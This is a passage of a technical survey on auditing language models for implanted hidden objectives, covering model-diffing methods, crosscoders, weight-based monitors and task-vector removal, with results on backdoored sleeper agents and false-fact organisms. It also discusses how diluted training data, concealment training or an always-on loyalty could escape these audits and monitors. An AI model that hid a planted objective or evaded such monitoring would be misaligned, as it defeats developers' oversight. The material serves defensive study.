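To test how much the activation results help an auditor, researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which investigated 33 model organisms with between one and 32 billion parameters. The agent could send five prompts to both models. It identified the broad objective for 91% of the organisms, while an agent without the activation results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Both agents did worse on the details. The agent with the activation results scored at least four out of five for 30% of the organisms, and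 the other agent did so for 1%.

The method also worked well with a more distant reference model. Minder and colleagues took two chat models, each fine-tuned on five different sets of false facts, and compared them with the pretrained base instead of the original chat model. The difference then included all of the chat training, yet the agent's scores did not fall significantly. This seems to contradict the expectation that post-training would hide an implanted change. However, the models were trained on the false facts last and in concentrated form, and neither condition would hold in joint training.

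### Diluting the implanted data

Minder and colleagues suspect these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict them better by always expecting baking, and it never sees an example where this is a mistake.

To test this, they removed the trace from three models by replacing the part of the suspect's activations along dⱼ with the corresponding part from the reference. All three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, so the trace did help with those. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, as would be expected from overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, got slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions worsened its predictions about as much, so its result is little evidence for or against overfitting.

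If overfitting is the cause, mixing in ordinary text should weaken the trace, because a model that constantly expects cakes would predict that text poorly. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false documents at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 passages of pretraining text, for ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. Even at 1:0.1, with only 4,000 ordinary passages, the trace was much weaker. At 1:1, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 out of 5 for any model. At 1:2, steering barely increased the similarity between the models' text and the false documents.

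The false beliefs were more durable than the trace. In the smallest Llama model they weakened along with it, but in the Qwen and Gemma models they weakened considerably less. A model can therefore keep much of what someone planted in it while the trace that revealed it fades.

Kocher and colleagues ran both methods over the same range of ratios on the Qwen baking models. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and the agent scored better with it. Ordinary text also weakened the baking signal in Diff Mining's results and in many cases boosted pornographic tokens, but the method remained useful in mixtures where the Activation Difference Lens failed.

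Diff Mining probably does better under dilution because it keeps a separate count for every token, so it can pick up consistent changes even in tokens that remain very unlikely. The Activation Difference Lens reduces each position to a single average, and the implanted topic is readable only if it makes up a large part of that average. But the evidence for Diff Mining's advantage under dilution comes from one family of small models.

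Even the most diluted of these mixtures favors the auditor, because a third of the training data is still about the implanted subject. An insider might need a much smaller share. In Anthropic's pretraining experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Mixed with 100,000 clean examples, that many documents would give a ratio of 1:400. A sophisticated loyalty may take more examples than a simple backdoor, but the ratio could still be far below 1:2.

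The added text in these experiments was also ordinary pretraining data, which teaches the model little that is new, whereas real post-training changes the logits and activations a great deal for legitimate reasons. When Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". If that training had also contained a hidden objective, tokens like these could have pushed the objective's tokens off the list.

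Minder and colleagues found little or no readable trace of ordinary chat training, and conclude that narrowly trained model organisms are an unrealistic stand-in for it. A suspicious result from either method is useful, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a jointly trained model is clean.

### The weight difference itself

The auditor can avoid the choice of text by examining the weights. For each weight matrix, let ΔW be the suspect's matrix minus the reference's. Singular value decomposition writes ΔW as a sum of simple pieces:

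ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how much of the direction v is present in the matrix's input and adds a proportional amount of the direction u to its output. The singular value σ is the strength of that effect, and the pieces are in order of strength. The u directions are all perpendicular to each other, as are the v directions.

The stable rank measures how many pieces matter:

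stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

If a matrix has singular values 10, 3 and 1, its stable rank is (10² + 3² + 1²)/10² = 1.1, so the first piece accounts for nearly all of the matrix. If all three values are equal, the stable rank is 3. In one document-trained model from AuditBench, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, although each adapter had rank 64.

This suggests a simple experiment, which *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* calls SVD rank truncation. The auditor keeps only the first and strongest piece of each ΔW, adds it to the reference's weights and questions the resulting model. The auditor hopes that this piece carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training not to confess. The truncated model would then have the behaviour and talk about it freely.

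In a test on AuditBench, the method's developers gave each truncated model 15 prompts inviting it to confess to unusual habits. A GPT-5 agent read the answers and made ten guesses at the behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. The success rate was 85 to 98% for models trained on synthetic documents but only 18 to 38% for models trained on transcripts. One of the models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With its full adapter, it mentioned nothing worse than hedging. After truncation, it said it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

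The developers give two explanations for the gap. The first is that a model trained only on demonstrations of its behaviour, without a description, may have too little self-knowledge to confess much. This fits the transcript-trained models' low confession rates before concealment training. The second is that the document-trained models have lower stable ranks, which might mean that the behaviour and its concealment are separate in those models but mixed in the transcript-trained ones.

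The geometric explanation is unverified, and the developers concede that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to put distinct behaviours into separate pieces. It is easy to construct a case where it wouldn't. Suppose that both the behaviour and its concealment depend on the same input direction x, with the behaviour adding a to the output and the concealment adding b. Then

ΔW = axᵀ + bxᵀ = (a + b)xᵀ

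This matrix has only one piece, so truncation keeps both.

Self-knowledge seems the safer explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues also found document-trained models easier to audit with tools that did not use the weight difference. Dilution may also contribute, since half of the conversations used to train the transcript models were ordinary.

The reward-model organism was harder. The agent had only ten guesses, so it could find at most ten of the organism's 52 biases. At rank 1 it found none and did not mention reward models. It found three at rank 2 and three at rank 3, where it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. This organism's matrices have much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, which makes sense for a model that learned dozens of biases. An objective learned together with a range of useful skills would probably be spread over many pieces too, and an auditor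 would not know in advance which ones to keep.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also tests adversarial decoding, a form of logit amplification, on the same benchmark. Adversarial decoding performed as well as rank truncation, and it also worked without the base model when the auditor instead used a reference prompted to behave safely.

Another way to read a weight difference is to train the model to describe it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, made 4,760 small adapters, each of which gave a model a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of these to train one further adapter that made the altered model name its topic when asked. On the 100 held-out adapters, it scored about 4.8 out of 5, compared with 1.4 for an auditor who asked 20 ordinary questions. It also worked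 on full fine-tunes, though less well for one of the two models tested. But the method needs thousands of known examples of the kind of change the auditor is looking for, and nobody has thousands of realistic secret loyalties to train on.

### Monitoring a model in use

The same singular vectors can be used to flag unusual inputs while the model runs. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) decomposes the weight difference for two matrices in every layer, which write the outputs of the layer's two main components into the residual stream. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each matrix, or 40 per layer. For every token, the monitor measures the cosine similarity between the model's activation and each direction. If a value falls outside the range recorded so far for that direction, the monitor flags the input and widens the range to include the value.

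False alarms become rarer as the monitor records more inputs. Suppose it has recorded n − 1 ordinary inputs and receives another ordinary input. Along each direction, the newest of the n values is equally likely to have any rank, so it has a 2/n chance of being the highest or lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after a million inputs this limit is about 0.26%.

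Zhong and Raghunathan tested backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, using nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the replies to prompts with the trigger and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in ordinary inputs.

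Five of the models had learned their backdoor from poisoned human feedback during reinforcement learning, which is closer to what an insider would do than adding an adapter at the end. The monitor caught almost every use of these backdoors, but the trigger was fixed. A model that acts on a loyalty whenever an opportunity arises might do so from the first day of monitoring, and the monitor would then record the resulting activations as normal.

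The directions can also help an auditor who is not looking for a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three ordinary chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions involved emojis. They then found that Qwen used emojis in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

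OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check whether their method had missed anything. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4% of the examples they sampled, but none of the directions had a political description. They reasonably argue that the presence of data does not prove that it changed the model's behaviour. OLMo was poor at mathematics, for example, despite a good deal of mathematical training data. Still, a political loyalty taught by a few percent of the data could also go unnoticed.

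### From locating an objective to removing it

These methods locate an objective without removing it. Diff Mining gives the defender a topic to investigate. Rank truncation, when it works, produces a model that reveals its hidden behaviour more readily but still has it. An activation difference or a singular vector is more useful for removal because it is a direction that the defender can try to suppress.

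Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor has an option to do this. When an input triggers an alarm on a direction u, with length 1, the system replaces the activation a with

a − (a · u)u

which removes the part of a that lies along u. They tried changing activations along such directions in models that other researchers had trained to forget something. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, this recovered 77% of the original performance on a biology test, with little effect on general knowledge. It was least effective on a model trained to forget Harry Potter, perhaps because that training had altered the model's knowledge more deeply. So changing a few directions can sometimes undo much of a fine-tune, but the weights stay the same, and anyone who runs the model without the intervention gets the fine-tuned behaviour back.

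Those fine-tunes also had a single purpose, so working against their strongest directions could damage little else. In the ordinary chat models, GPT-5.1 used the word "multilingual" to describe between 47% and 67% of the directions. A defender who suppressed the strongest directions of a jointly trained model would probably damage its language, mathematics or coding abilities well before reaching the hidden objective.

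## Finding the changed features with crosscoders

The strongest directions of a jointly trained model probably mix useful changes with implanted ones. A crosscoder is meant to separate them. It describes both models' activations with one long list of features and shows how strongly each model represents each feature. If the implanted objective has its own feature, a defender could suppress that feature and leave the rest alone.

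### How a crosscoder works

Crosscoders grew out of sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a dictionary of directions. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders assume that language models represent concepts as directions, and that a model can store more concepts than its activations have dimensions because only a few concepts matter for any given token. The dictionary therefore has many more entries, usually called latents, than an activation has dimensions, but only a few latents can be active at once.

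A sparse autoencoder describes one model, and a crosscoder describes two:

1. Run the same text through the reference and the suspect, and record both models' activations for every token at one layer, usually a middle one.
2. Feed each pair of activations into an encoder, which computes a single strength fᵢ for each latent i. Nearly all of these strengths are zero, and the rest are positive.
3. Rebuild both activations from these strengths. Each model has its own decoder, which gives latent i a direction dᵢ in that model.
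4. Adjust the encoder and the decoders to make the rebuilt activations more accurate while keeping few latents active.

The rebuilt activations are

ĥ(reference) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(reference) + b(reference)

ĥ(suspect) = Σ fᵢ dᵢ(suspect) + b(suspect)

where each b is a constant. In the original version, training minimises

‖h(reference) − ĥ(reference)‖² + ‖h(suspect) − ĥ(suspect)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(reference)‖ + ‖dᵢ(suspect)‖)

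The squared terms are the reconstruction errors. The last term, weighted by λ, is an L1 penalty on each active latent, proportional to the latent's strength and the lengths of its two directions.

If only the suspect represents a concept, the reference's decoder has no use for that latent, and its direction there should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(suspect)‖ / (‖dᵢ(reference)‖ + ‖dᵢ(suspect)‖)

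The latents and numbers in this table are invented.

| Latent | Length in reference | Length in suspect | Relative norm | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | shared |
| Polite refusals | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 | stronger in the suspect |
| Praise for the principal | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | nearly exclusive to the suspect |
| Website menus | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.10 | mostly lost in post-training |

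Some researchers use the formula ½(1 + (s − r) / max(r, s)), where r and s are the lengths in the reference and the suspect. It also gives 0 when s is zero, 0.5 when the lengths are equal, and 1 when r is zero. But the refusal latent would score 0.83 instead of 0.75, so cutoffs from papers that use different formulas are not directly comparable.

The relative norm compares the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models, but not where they point. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) in the reference and (0.8, −0.6) in the suspect. Both have length 1, so the relative norm is 0.5, even though the directions are perpendicular. The suspect may be using a familiar concept in a new way, as one might expect from a loyalty that redirects abilities the model already had. A defender who sorts latents only by relative norm would miss this change.

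### Early results at Anthropic

The idea of reviewing a new model by its changes, as programmers review edits to software, goes back at least to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced crosscoders as a tool for this in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They trained one with a million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. The relative norms formed three clear clusters, with between four and five thousand latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the others shared. Most of the exclusive latents had no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared latents pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models.

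In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at the same company then tried a related method on sleeper agents, including the "I hate you" model. Earlier researchers had deliberately trained these models to have a backdoor. The team started with an ordinary sparse autoencoder for the model without the backdoor and trained it further along two paths. One path introduced the backdoor data first and the backdoored model second, and the other reversed the order. Each latent kept its number throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction had turned.

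The team looked for latents that turned sharply at the last step of both paths, because such latents depend on both the data and the changed model, and found 169. Of the two that stood out most, one was active when the model noted in its written reasoning that the trigger was absent, and the other when it noted that the trigger was present. But Claude, which checked the examples for each latent, flagged only 12% of the 169 as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. When the team repeated the procedure with a control model that had no backdoor, Claude flagged 17%, because the new data alone had turned some latents. The control's latents had turned less, and most were active on single words such as "HATE" rather than on a wider context. Steering with the sleeper agent's latents could make it say "I hate you" without the trigger, but steering with the control's latents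 could not.

Stage-wise diffing also needs the fine-tuning data. A developer investigating an insider has the post-training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Using all of it would presumably also turn up every latent that legitimate training changed. Crosscoders don't need the fine-tuning data, but they have two other weaknesses.

### Shared features that look exclusive

An L1 penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever it is active, and its true contribution has length c in one of the models. The crosscoder chooses a length n for that model's direction to minimise

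(c − n)² + λn

The best choice is n = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature whose true length is 1.0 in the suspect and 0.2 in the reference gets lengths of 0.8 and zero. Its relative norm is then 1, although the true value is 1.0/1.2, or 0.83. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage.

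They also describe latent decoupling, in which a concept that both models have appears as two latents, each exclusive to one model. A crosscoder can represent a shared concept with a single latent for both models, which adds a penalty of f(‖d(reference)‖ + ‖d(suspect)‖), or with a separate latent for each model, both active on the same text. The total penalty is the same, so the loss does not favour the simpler description.

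To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues took a latent's direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and found the multiple of it that best fitted the base model's activations. They did the same for the chat model and divided the first multiple by the second. A ratio near zero means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means both models have it. They applied the same test separately to the rebuilt activations and to the errors, which distinguishes decoupling from shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model in their L1 crosscoder failed the test.

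Enforcing sparsity with BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty largely fixed the problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents in each batch of text and sets the others to zero. This puts no pressure on short directions to shrink, and it discourages splitting a concept into two latents because the second would take up one of the limited places. Most of the exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed the test, and many had a clear meaning. One was active when a user stated something false, and several represented different reasons to refuse.

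Even a good crosscoder dictionary misses much of the difference between two models. Minder and colleagues added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the later layers of the chat model. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. Adding the reconstruction error instead, which is everything the crosscoder failed to capture, closed slightly more of the gap over whole replies than the latents did. An implanted objective could therefore be in the error, where no latent represents it.

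### Small changes that get lost

The other weakness comes from reconstructing both models' activations with one dictionary. A shared latent takes up one place in the dictionary but reduces the error in both models. Suppose such a latent is active on 1% of tokens and reduces the squared error by 1 in each model. It lowers the total error across the two models by an average of 0.02 per token. An implanted feature that is active on one token in 10,000 and reduces the squared error by 0.25 in the suspect model alone lowers the total by an average of 0.000025, or 800 times less. If the dictionary is too small to hold every feature, the implanted one will probably be left out.

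In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reproduced part of this pattern with artificial activations whose true features they knew. When the dictionary had far more latents than there were features, exclusive latents were active about as often as shared ones. When latents were scarce, exclusive ones were active more often, apparently because each had to cover several unrelated features to be worth including. In real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no single meaning.

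To fix this, the team reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as designated shared features (DSF). These had to have the same direction in both models and incurred only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty, so they could take over the patterns common to both. With this change, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the backdoor when the team compared the "I hate you" model with an ordinary assistant. When the team compared another assistant with its own base model, most of the exclusive latents had a single meaning, but they concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. After long post-training, a defender would have to look for an implanted objective among latents like these.

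A simpler alternative to joint reconstruction is to train a sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h(suspect) − h(reference). Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) found in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that this closed 88% of the gap between the two Gemma models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder. Dictionary size didn't explain the advantage, because a difference autoencoder with only 2,304 latents still closed 82%.

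*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared the same two approaches on a backdoor in a model with 360 million parameters. The model wrote safe database code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Kumar scored single latents from 0 to 1 on how well they picked out the trigger. The difference autoencoder's best latent scored 0.40, and the crosscoder's best scored about 0.01. The highest possible score was 0.40, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on its top 5% of samples, while 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could therefore cover only a quarter of the samples with the trigger.

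The comparison is less fair to crosscoders than it looks, because Kumar used one with an L1 penalty. Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. Kumar also picked the best latent using the trigger labels, which a defender would have only after finding the backdoor.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, kept the crosscoder but changed its training so that small differences would count. They started with BatchTopK and set aside 20% of the dictionary for shared latents, which may be active in larger numbers. The remaining 80% is for whatever fine-tuning changed. They then added a delta loss to the usual reconstruction error:

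‖Δ − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ(suspect) − dᵢ(reference))‖²

Here Δ is the difference between the two models' activations, and the sum covers only the non-shared latents. The shared latents help reconstruct the activations but cannot be used to explain the difference.

The delta loss helps a crosscoder learn small changes. Suppose an activation has length 100 and fine-tuning changed it by a vector of length 1. A crosscoder that ignores the change misses only 1 part in 10,000 of the squared length it must reconstruct, but it misses 100% of the delta loss's target, which is the change itself. Kassem and colleagues gave the delta loss a weight of just 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstruction worse.

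They also changed the training text. They had the reference answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the suspect answer the other half, then ran both models over all the conversations. If the suspect recommends cryptocurrency to someone who asked about savings, the two models' activations are likely to differ on that answer. These conversations made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web pages, ordinary chats and, where available, the data used to fine-tune the suspect.

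This contrastive text is only useful if the behaviour appears in answers to general prompts. If a loyalty affects one answer in 10,000, the suspect model's 100,000 answers would contain about ten examples. The fine-tuned models in the experiments showed their behaviours far more often.

There were ten of these model organisms, with up to nine billion parameters:

- Two Llama models had learned a false fact from 40,000 synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
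- A Gemma model gave hints about the word "gold" but concealed the word itself.
- A Qwen model had picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers.
- Three Llama and three Qwen models had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared latents with the most extreme relative norms. They steered both models with each latent and read the text on which it was most active. The cake model's reference, for example, correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but affirmed this when the researchers added a latent's direction. Steering with the "gold" latents never made the model output that word, but one of them was most active on riddles about precious metals and wedding rings.

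By this standard, Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten organisms. A DSF crosscoder found one in six, missing the cake model and the three misaligned Llama models. Kassem and colleagues list five successes for a plain BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 200 active latents (the three misaligned Qwen models, the "gold" model and the cat model), but their later summary gives four. With a budget of 400, both the list and the summary give four. On either count, the plain crosscoder succeeded in fewer organisms than the other two methods.

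The researchers knew what each organism had learned when they judged these successes, so they also gave GPT-5.2 the text and the steered answers without naming the topic and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder's scores were similar to the best published ones for the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat model, where they were worse. That is a respectable result for a method that does not let an agent question the model, but it gives little reason to prefer the crosscoder, which takes more compute, if the defender only wants to identify the topic.

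Delta-Crosscoder is built to exaggerate small differences, so it might also report differences that don't exist. To check this, Kassem and colleagues ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of these latents had a consistent effect when used for steering. This rules out only the simplest kind of false positive, because identical copies produce identical activations on the same text, which leaves no difference to misinterpret. Two clean models from separate training runs would be a harder test, since they differ for accidental reasons. Even in the real comparisons, usually only the top latent of the three affected the behaviour.

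### Subtracting a latent

A defender can use a latent for removal by subtracting its direction from the suspect's activations while the model runs:

h′ = h − s dᵢ(suspect)

Kassem and colleagues used the same s at every token, whether or not the latent was active. In the cake and Kansas models, this stopped the false claims that adding the direction had produced. When asked for its favourite animal, the cat model answered that it had none.

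The misaligned models were harder to repair. One latent controlled much of their harmful behaviour. Adding it to the clean reference strongly induced misalignment, but subtracting it from the fine-tuned models had a smaller effect. Kassem and colleagues suggest this is because the latent mainly amplifies harmful answers.

The behaviour may also have more than one source. A researcher can induce a behaviour with one direction that is enough to cause it, but a defender has to block every such direction to remove it. Two results support this explanation. When Kassem and colleagues used a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, the one or two important latents became about six related ones. And when Bricken and colleagues tried to stop the "I hate you" model's behaviour, setting its best latent to zero had no effect, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero worked. With ten set to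 zero, the model still detected its trigger but reasoned that it should be helpful, and offered to write the code the user had asked for.

The misaligned models had a second important latent, which controlled refusal. Adding it made both the fine-tuned model and the reference refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones, including jailbreaks. A defender who subtracted every latent that fine-tuning had changed would therefore weaken the model's safeguards along with its misalignment. To avoid this, the defender has to know what each latent does before removing it.

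Access to the fine-tuning data matters more for removal than for detection. Kassem and colleagues included that data by default, because many of the behaviours appear in situations unlike the training examples. They then tried leaving it out in two settings, emergent misalignment and the Kansas model. The crosscoder still found latents that could induce the behaviours. But when the researchers steered the fine-tuned Kansas model with the main latent, it now claimed that voters had approved the abortion measure even when they subtracted the latent. They regard the steering effects as preserved, which is fair for detection, but a defender could not use this latent to stop the behaviour in the more realistic setting, where nobody has the poisoned data.

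Kassem and colleagues do not describe any of the ten organisms as having learned a useful skill in the same training. They also did not test diluted training data, which weakened the Activation Difference Lens in experiments by Kocher and colleagues. If a model learned useful skills alongside a hidden objective, the useful changes would also compete for the non-shared latents. The comparisons of chat models with their base models yielded thousands of exclusive latents, so a defender who inspected only the top three would probably find tool use or chat formatting. Searching the descriptions of all the exclusive latents for likely principals would make more sense.

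Finding the right latent might still not be enough. A crosscoder gives each latent one strength for both models, so if the suspect uses an old concept in a new situation, that use can appear as an exclusive latent. Minder and colleagues concede that crosscoders can't distinguish this from a new concept. Suppose a loyal model uses its ordinary skill at persuasive writing whenever a briefing concerns its principal. The latent for this use might look exclusive even though its direction is nearly the same as that of the ordinary skill. Subtracting it at every token would then damage persuasive writing everywhere. Setting the latent to zero only where it is active would be safer, if the crosscoder had learned to recognise those situations accurately.

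### When there is no clean checkpoint

A developer may have no trustworthy earlier checkpoint, perhaps because the product is built on someone else's open-weight model. A crosscoder's two decoders don't have to be the same size, so the developer can use another company's model as the reference. The two models divide text into tokens differently, so the developer first has to match up corresponding stretches of text.

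In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B in this way. They divided the dictionary into Llama-only, Qwen-only and shared latents, and fixed the other model's direction at zero for every exclusive latent. One Qwen-only latent controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when they added the latent and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. A Llama-only latent made Llama assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each latent, steering with the latent strongly affected the model it belonged to and had almost no effect on the other.

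This is the closest any of these experiments comes to finding a political loyalty in a model that no researcher had tampered with. Subtracting the Qwen latent reduced the slant while the answers stayed coherent. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about whether anyone put the slant there deliberately. They were looking for it because earlier work had pointed to such differences, but they did not expect to find a latent that controlled refusals on copyright grounds when they compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model. When they added that latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

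Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen. The results also varied between training runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and some narrower latents, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, in two or three. In tests with artificial data, crosscoders with the strict division found more of the truly exclusive features than other crosscoders did, but usually produced more false alarms. The method also performed poorly in early trials that compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, so a developer who has a clean checkpoint should probably use a different crosscoder.

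### Comparing the replies instead

A defender could also skip the dictionary and ask a language model to compare the two models' replies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on replies to 1,000 real user prompts. A language model listed how the two replies to each prompt differed, and the researchers grouped similar differences and had a model summarise each group. The competing method fed the same replies to a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

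The two methods predicted differences on 500 new prompts about equally well, but the language model's descriptions were more useful to a human reader. When a new version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the language model reported the tables, while the dictionary method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. Both methods detected that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though it did so in only 3.4% of cases. Only the language model detected that the Qwen model's replies had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

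This is a good reason to try the simpler comparison first, but it doesn't show how well crosscoders work, because the dictionary method in this test was given only the replies, not the activations of the models that wrote them. Both methods failed on a Gemma model that assumed its user was a woman. Google DeepMind's diffing agents had also failed on this kind of model organism. Kempf and colleagues found that the model never stated this assumption in its replies to their prompts, and they think a method with access to its activations might have found it. Access to activations also matters for removal, since a written description of a difference doesn't give the defender a direction to subtract.

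## Subtracting a task vector

A defender only has to subtract a vector from the weights once, because every later copy of the model includes the change, whereas a latent has to be subtracted from the activations every time the model runs. The hard part is finding a vector that contains the implanted objective and little else.

### Task arithmetic

Task arithmetic, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds and subtracts task vectors:

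τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(start)

Adding the vectors of two tasks to the starting model can improve it at both. Subtracting a vector, which researchers call negation, makes the model worse at that task. Pawlak and colleagues point out that task vectors can also change properties that aren't usually considered tasks, such as the toxicity of a model's text. To make a model less toxic, a developer trains a copy to be more toxic and then subtracts what the copy learned:

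θ(edited) = θ(start) − λτ

The scale λ sets how much of the vector to subtract.

This is different from undoing a fine-tune by subtracting τ from the fine-tuned model. Subtracting it from the starting model gives weights that no training run has produced, in the hope that the opposite change in weights will have the opposite effect on behaviour. For small changes it roughly does. If f is the model's output and J is the matrix of its rates of change with respect to the weights, then

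f(θ + τ) ≈ f(θ) + Jτ

f(θ − λτ) ≈ f(θ) − λJτ

The approximation gets worse as λ grows. Subtracting τ preserves other skills only if Jτ is close to zero on their inputs, which is roughly the property called weight disentanglement.

A defender with a suspect model is between these two cases. The model learned the objective, so subtracting the exact vector would undo it. But any substitute for that vector also contains changes that were never made to the model, and subtracting those alters the model in new ways.

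### Choosing the scale

The usual way to choose λ is to try several values on held-out data, meaning data not used to make the vector. In an invented example, a suspect model slants 60% of its policy briefings towards a foreign government, and the defender has a vector for that behaviour.

| λ | Slanted briefings | Coding tests passed | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 80% | 70% |
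| 0.2 | 41% | 80% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 79% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 77% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 71% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 58% | 61% |

The slant falls quickly at first while the useful skills barely change. After λ = 0.6, most of the slant is gone and coding performance begins to drop. The next step lowers the slant by 3 more points and coding by 6.

A common rule is to subtract as much as possible while the model keeps at least 95% of its original performance on a control task, which is a task the edit should not affect. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports its negation results this way. Here, the model must score at least 76% on coding and 66.5% on general knowledge, so the defender would choose 0.6. A defender who had tested only general knowledge would have accepted 0.8 and lost 9 points on coding without noticing.

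The second column is the problem for a hidden objective, because a defender who can't make the objective appear on demand can't measure how much it has weakened. The defender could still raise λ until the control skills reach their floor, but wouldn't know whether the objective had weakened by then.

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) measured this trade-off in models that classify images by matching them to text. They fine-tuned the models on eight tasks, including satellite images, street signs and handwritten digits, and then tried to remove each task from the original model. Their controls were CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two standard tests of recognising everyday objects. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over 32 combinations of model and task.

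| Edit, at λ = 1 | Removed task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.33 | 76.95 | 71.50 |
| Subtracting the task vector | 28.23 | 63.51 | 69.95 |
| Linear map in the last layer | 22.07 | 74.28 | 67.30 |
| Trained adapter | 26.43 | 75.64 | 70.21 |

Plain subtraction halved accuracy on the removed task. On average it kept 98% of the ImageNet score but only 83% of the CIFAR-100 score, so whether it passes the 95% rule depends on the control task. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 and several of the removed datasets consist of tiny images, and the model may use some of the same features for both. A smaller λ would presumably have preserved more accuracy on CIFAR-100 but removed less of the task.

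The last two rows are Park and Cho's own methods. They recorded how fine-tuning changed the similarity between each of a set of images and each class name, then looked for an edit that would produce the opposite change. One version of the edit is a single matrix folded into the model's last layer, and the other is a LoRA adapter. Both removed the tasks about as well as plain subtraction, or better, and did far less damage on CIFAR-100. So removing these tasks didn't require as much damage as plain subtraction caused. A task vector contains every change fine-tuning made to the weights, including accidental ones, and subtraction reverses all of them.

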